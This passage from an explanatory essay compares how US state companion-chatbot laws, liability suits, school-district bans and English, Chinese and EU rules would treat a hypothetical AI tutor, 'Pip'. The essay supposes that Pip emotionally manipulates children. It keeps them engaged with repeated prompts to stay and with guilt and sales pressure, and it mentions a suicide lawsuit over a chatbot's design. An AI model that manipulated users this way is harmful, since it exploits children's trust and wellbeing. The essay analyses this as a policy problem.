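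California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Neither law, as enacted, has a general exemption for education, though both exempt customer-service bots. California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. New York's covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Pip does all of these when it says, "I remember you'd fallen out with your friend. How are things now?", so it could fall under both laws. A tutor that remembered only a student's work on common denominators would probably fall under neither. Singer and Sheehan find it somewhat unclear how far both laws reach beyond companion apps.

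If these laws covered Pip, they would change it less than one might expect. They require notices that the user is not talking to a person, but such notices seem to do little to reduce a chatbot's influence. They also require a way of referring users at risk of suicide to help. California requires a reminder to take a break after three hours of continuous use, but few maths sessions last that long. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin describes the American approach as letting users decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot, while the law intervenes in extreme cases such as self-harm. It is questionable to assume that a child can make that decision when the school chose the chatbot.

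California also lets injured users sue, which could matter more than the notices because it gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no rule describes. 段 and colleagues report that in a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court declined at an early stage to accept that a chatbot's output is automatically protected speech, and allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's design to proceed. The parties later settled, so the case didn't establish what counts as a defective design. A family suing over Pip's goodbyes would have to show an injury, much as a regulator would under the EU's ban.

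School districts can act faster and more bluntly. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These measures would keep Pip out of lessons without anyone having to prove manipulation. They would also exclude a plain tutor with no face, memory or sales offers, and pupils would lose whatever they might have learned from it. A child could still use Pip at home, where no teacher would notice its repeated prompts to stay.

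### The same tutor under each set of rules

| | Forbids | Requires | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **England**: guidance with no penalties of its own | "I" statements and personas outside role-play; guilt, flattery, prolonging use and steering to paid plans | Time limits; reports on each pupil's emotional engagement; alerts to safeguarding staff | Voice; how long schools keep the reports; who checks compliance; tutors that families buy |
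| **China**: binding, with small fines and possible closure | Obstructing exit; harmful emotional manipulation; virtual partners and relatives for minors | AI notices; guardian's consent under 14; a minor mode; intervention when a user is in danger | How much emotional interaction brings a tutor within the rules; whether a virtual friend is "intimate" |
| **European Union**: binding, with very large fines | Manipulation or exploitation of age that is likely to cause significant harm; inferring emotions from biometric data in schools | From December 2027, risk controls for high-risk education systems; data protection rules already apply | Moods inferred from typed text; pressure whose harm is small or hard to prove; most home use |
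| **United States**: binding federal and state laws, plus district policies | Collecting data from under-13s without consent; student use of generative AI in some districts | Limits on keeping children's data; in California and New York, AI notices and suicide protocols for companion chatbots | Guilt and sales pressure in most tutoring; emotion inference with consent; privacy from age 13 under the federal children's rule |
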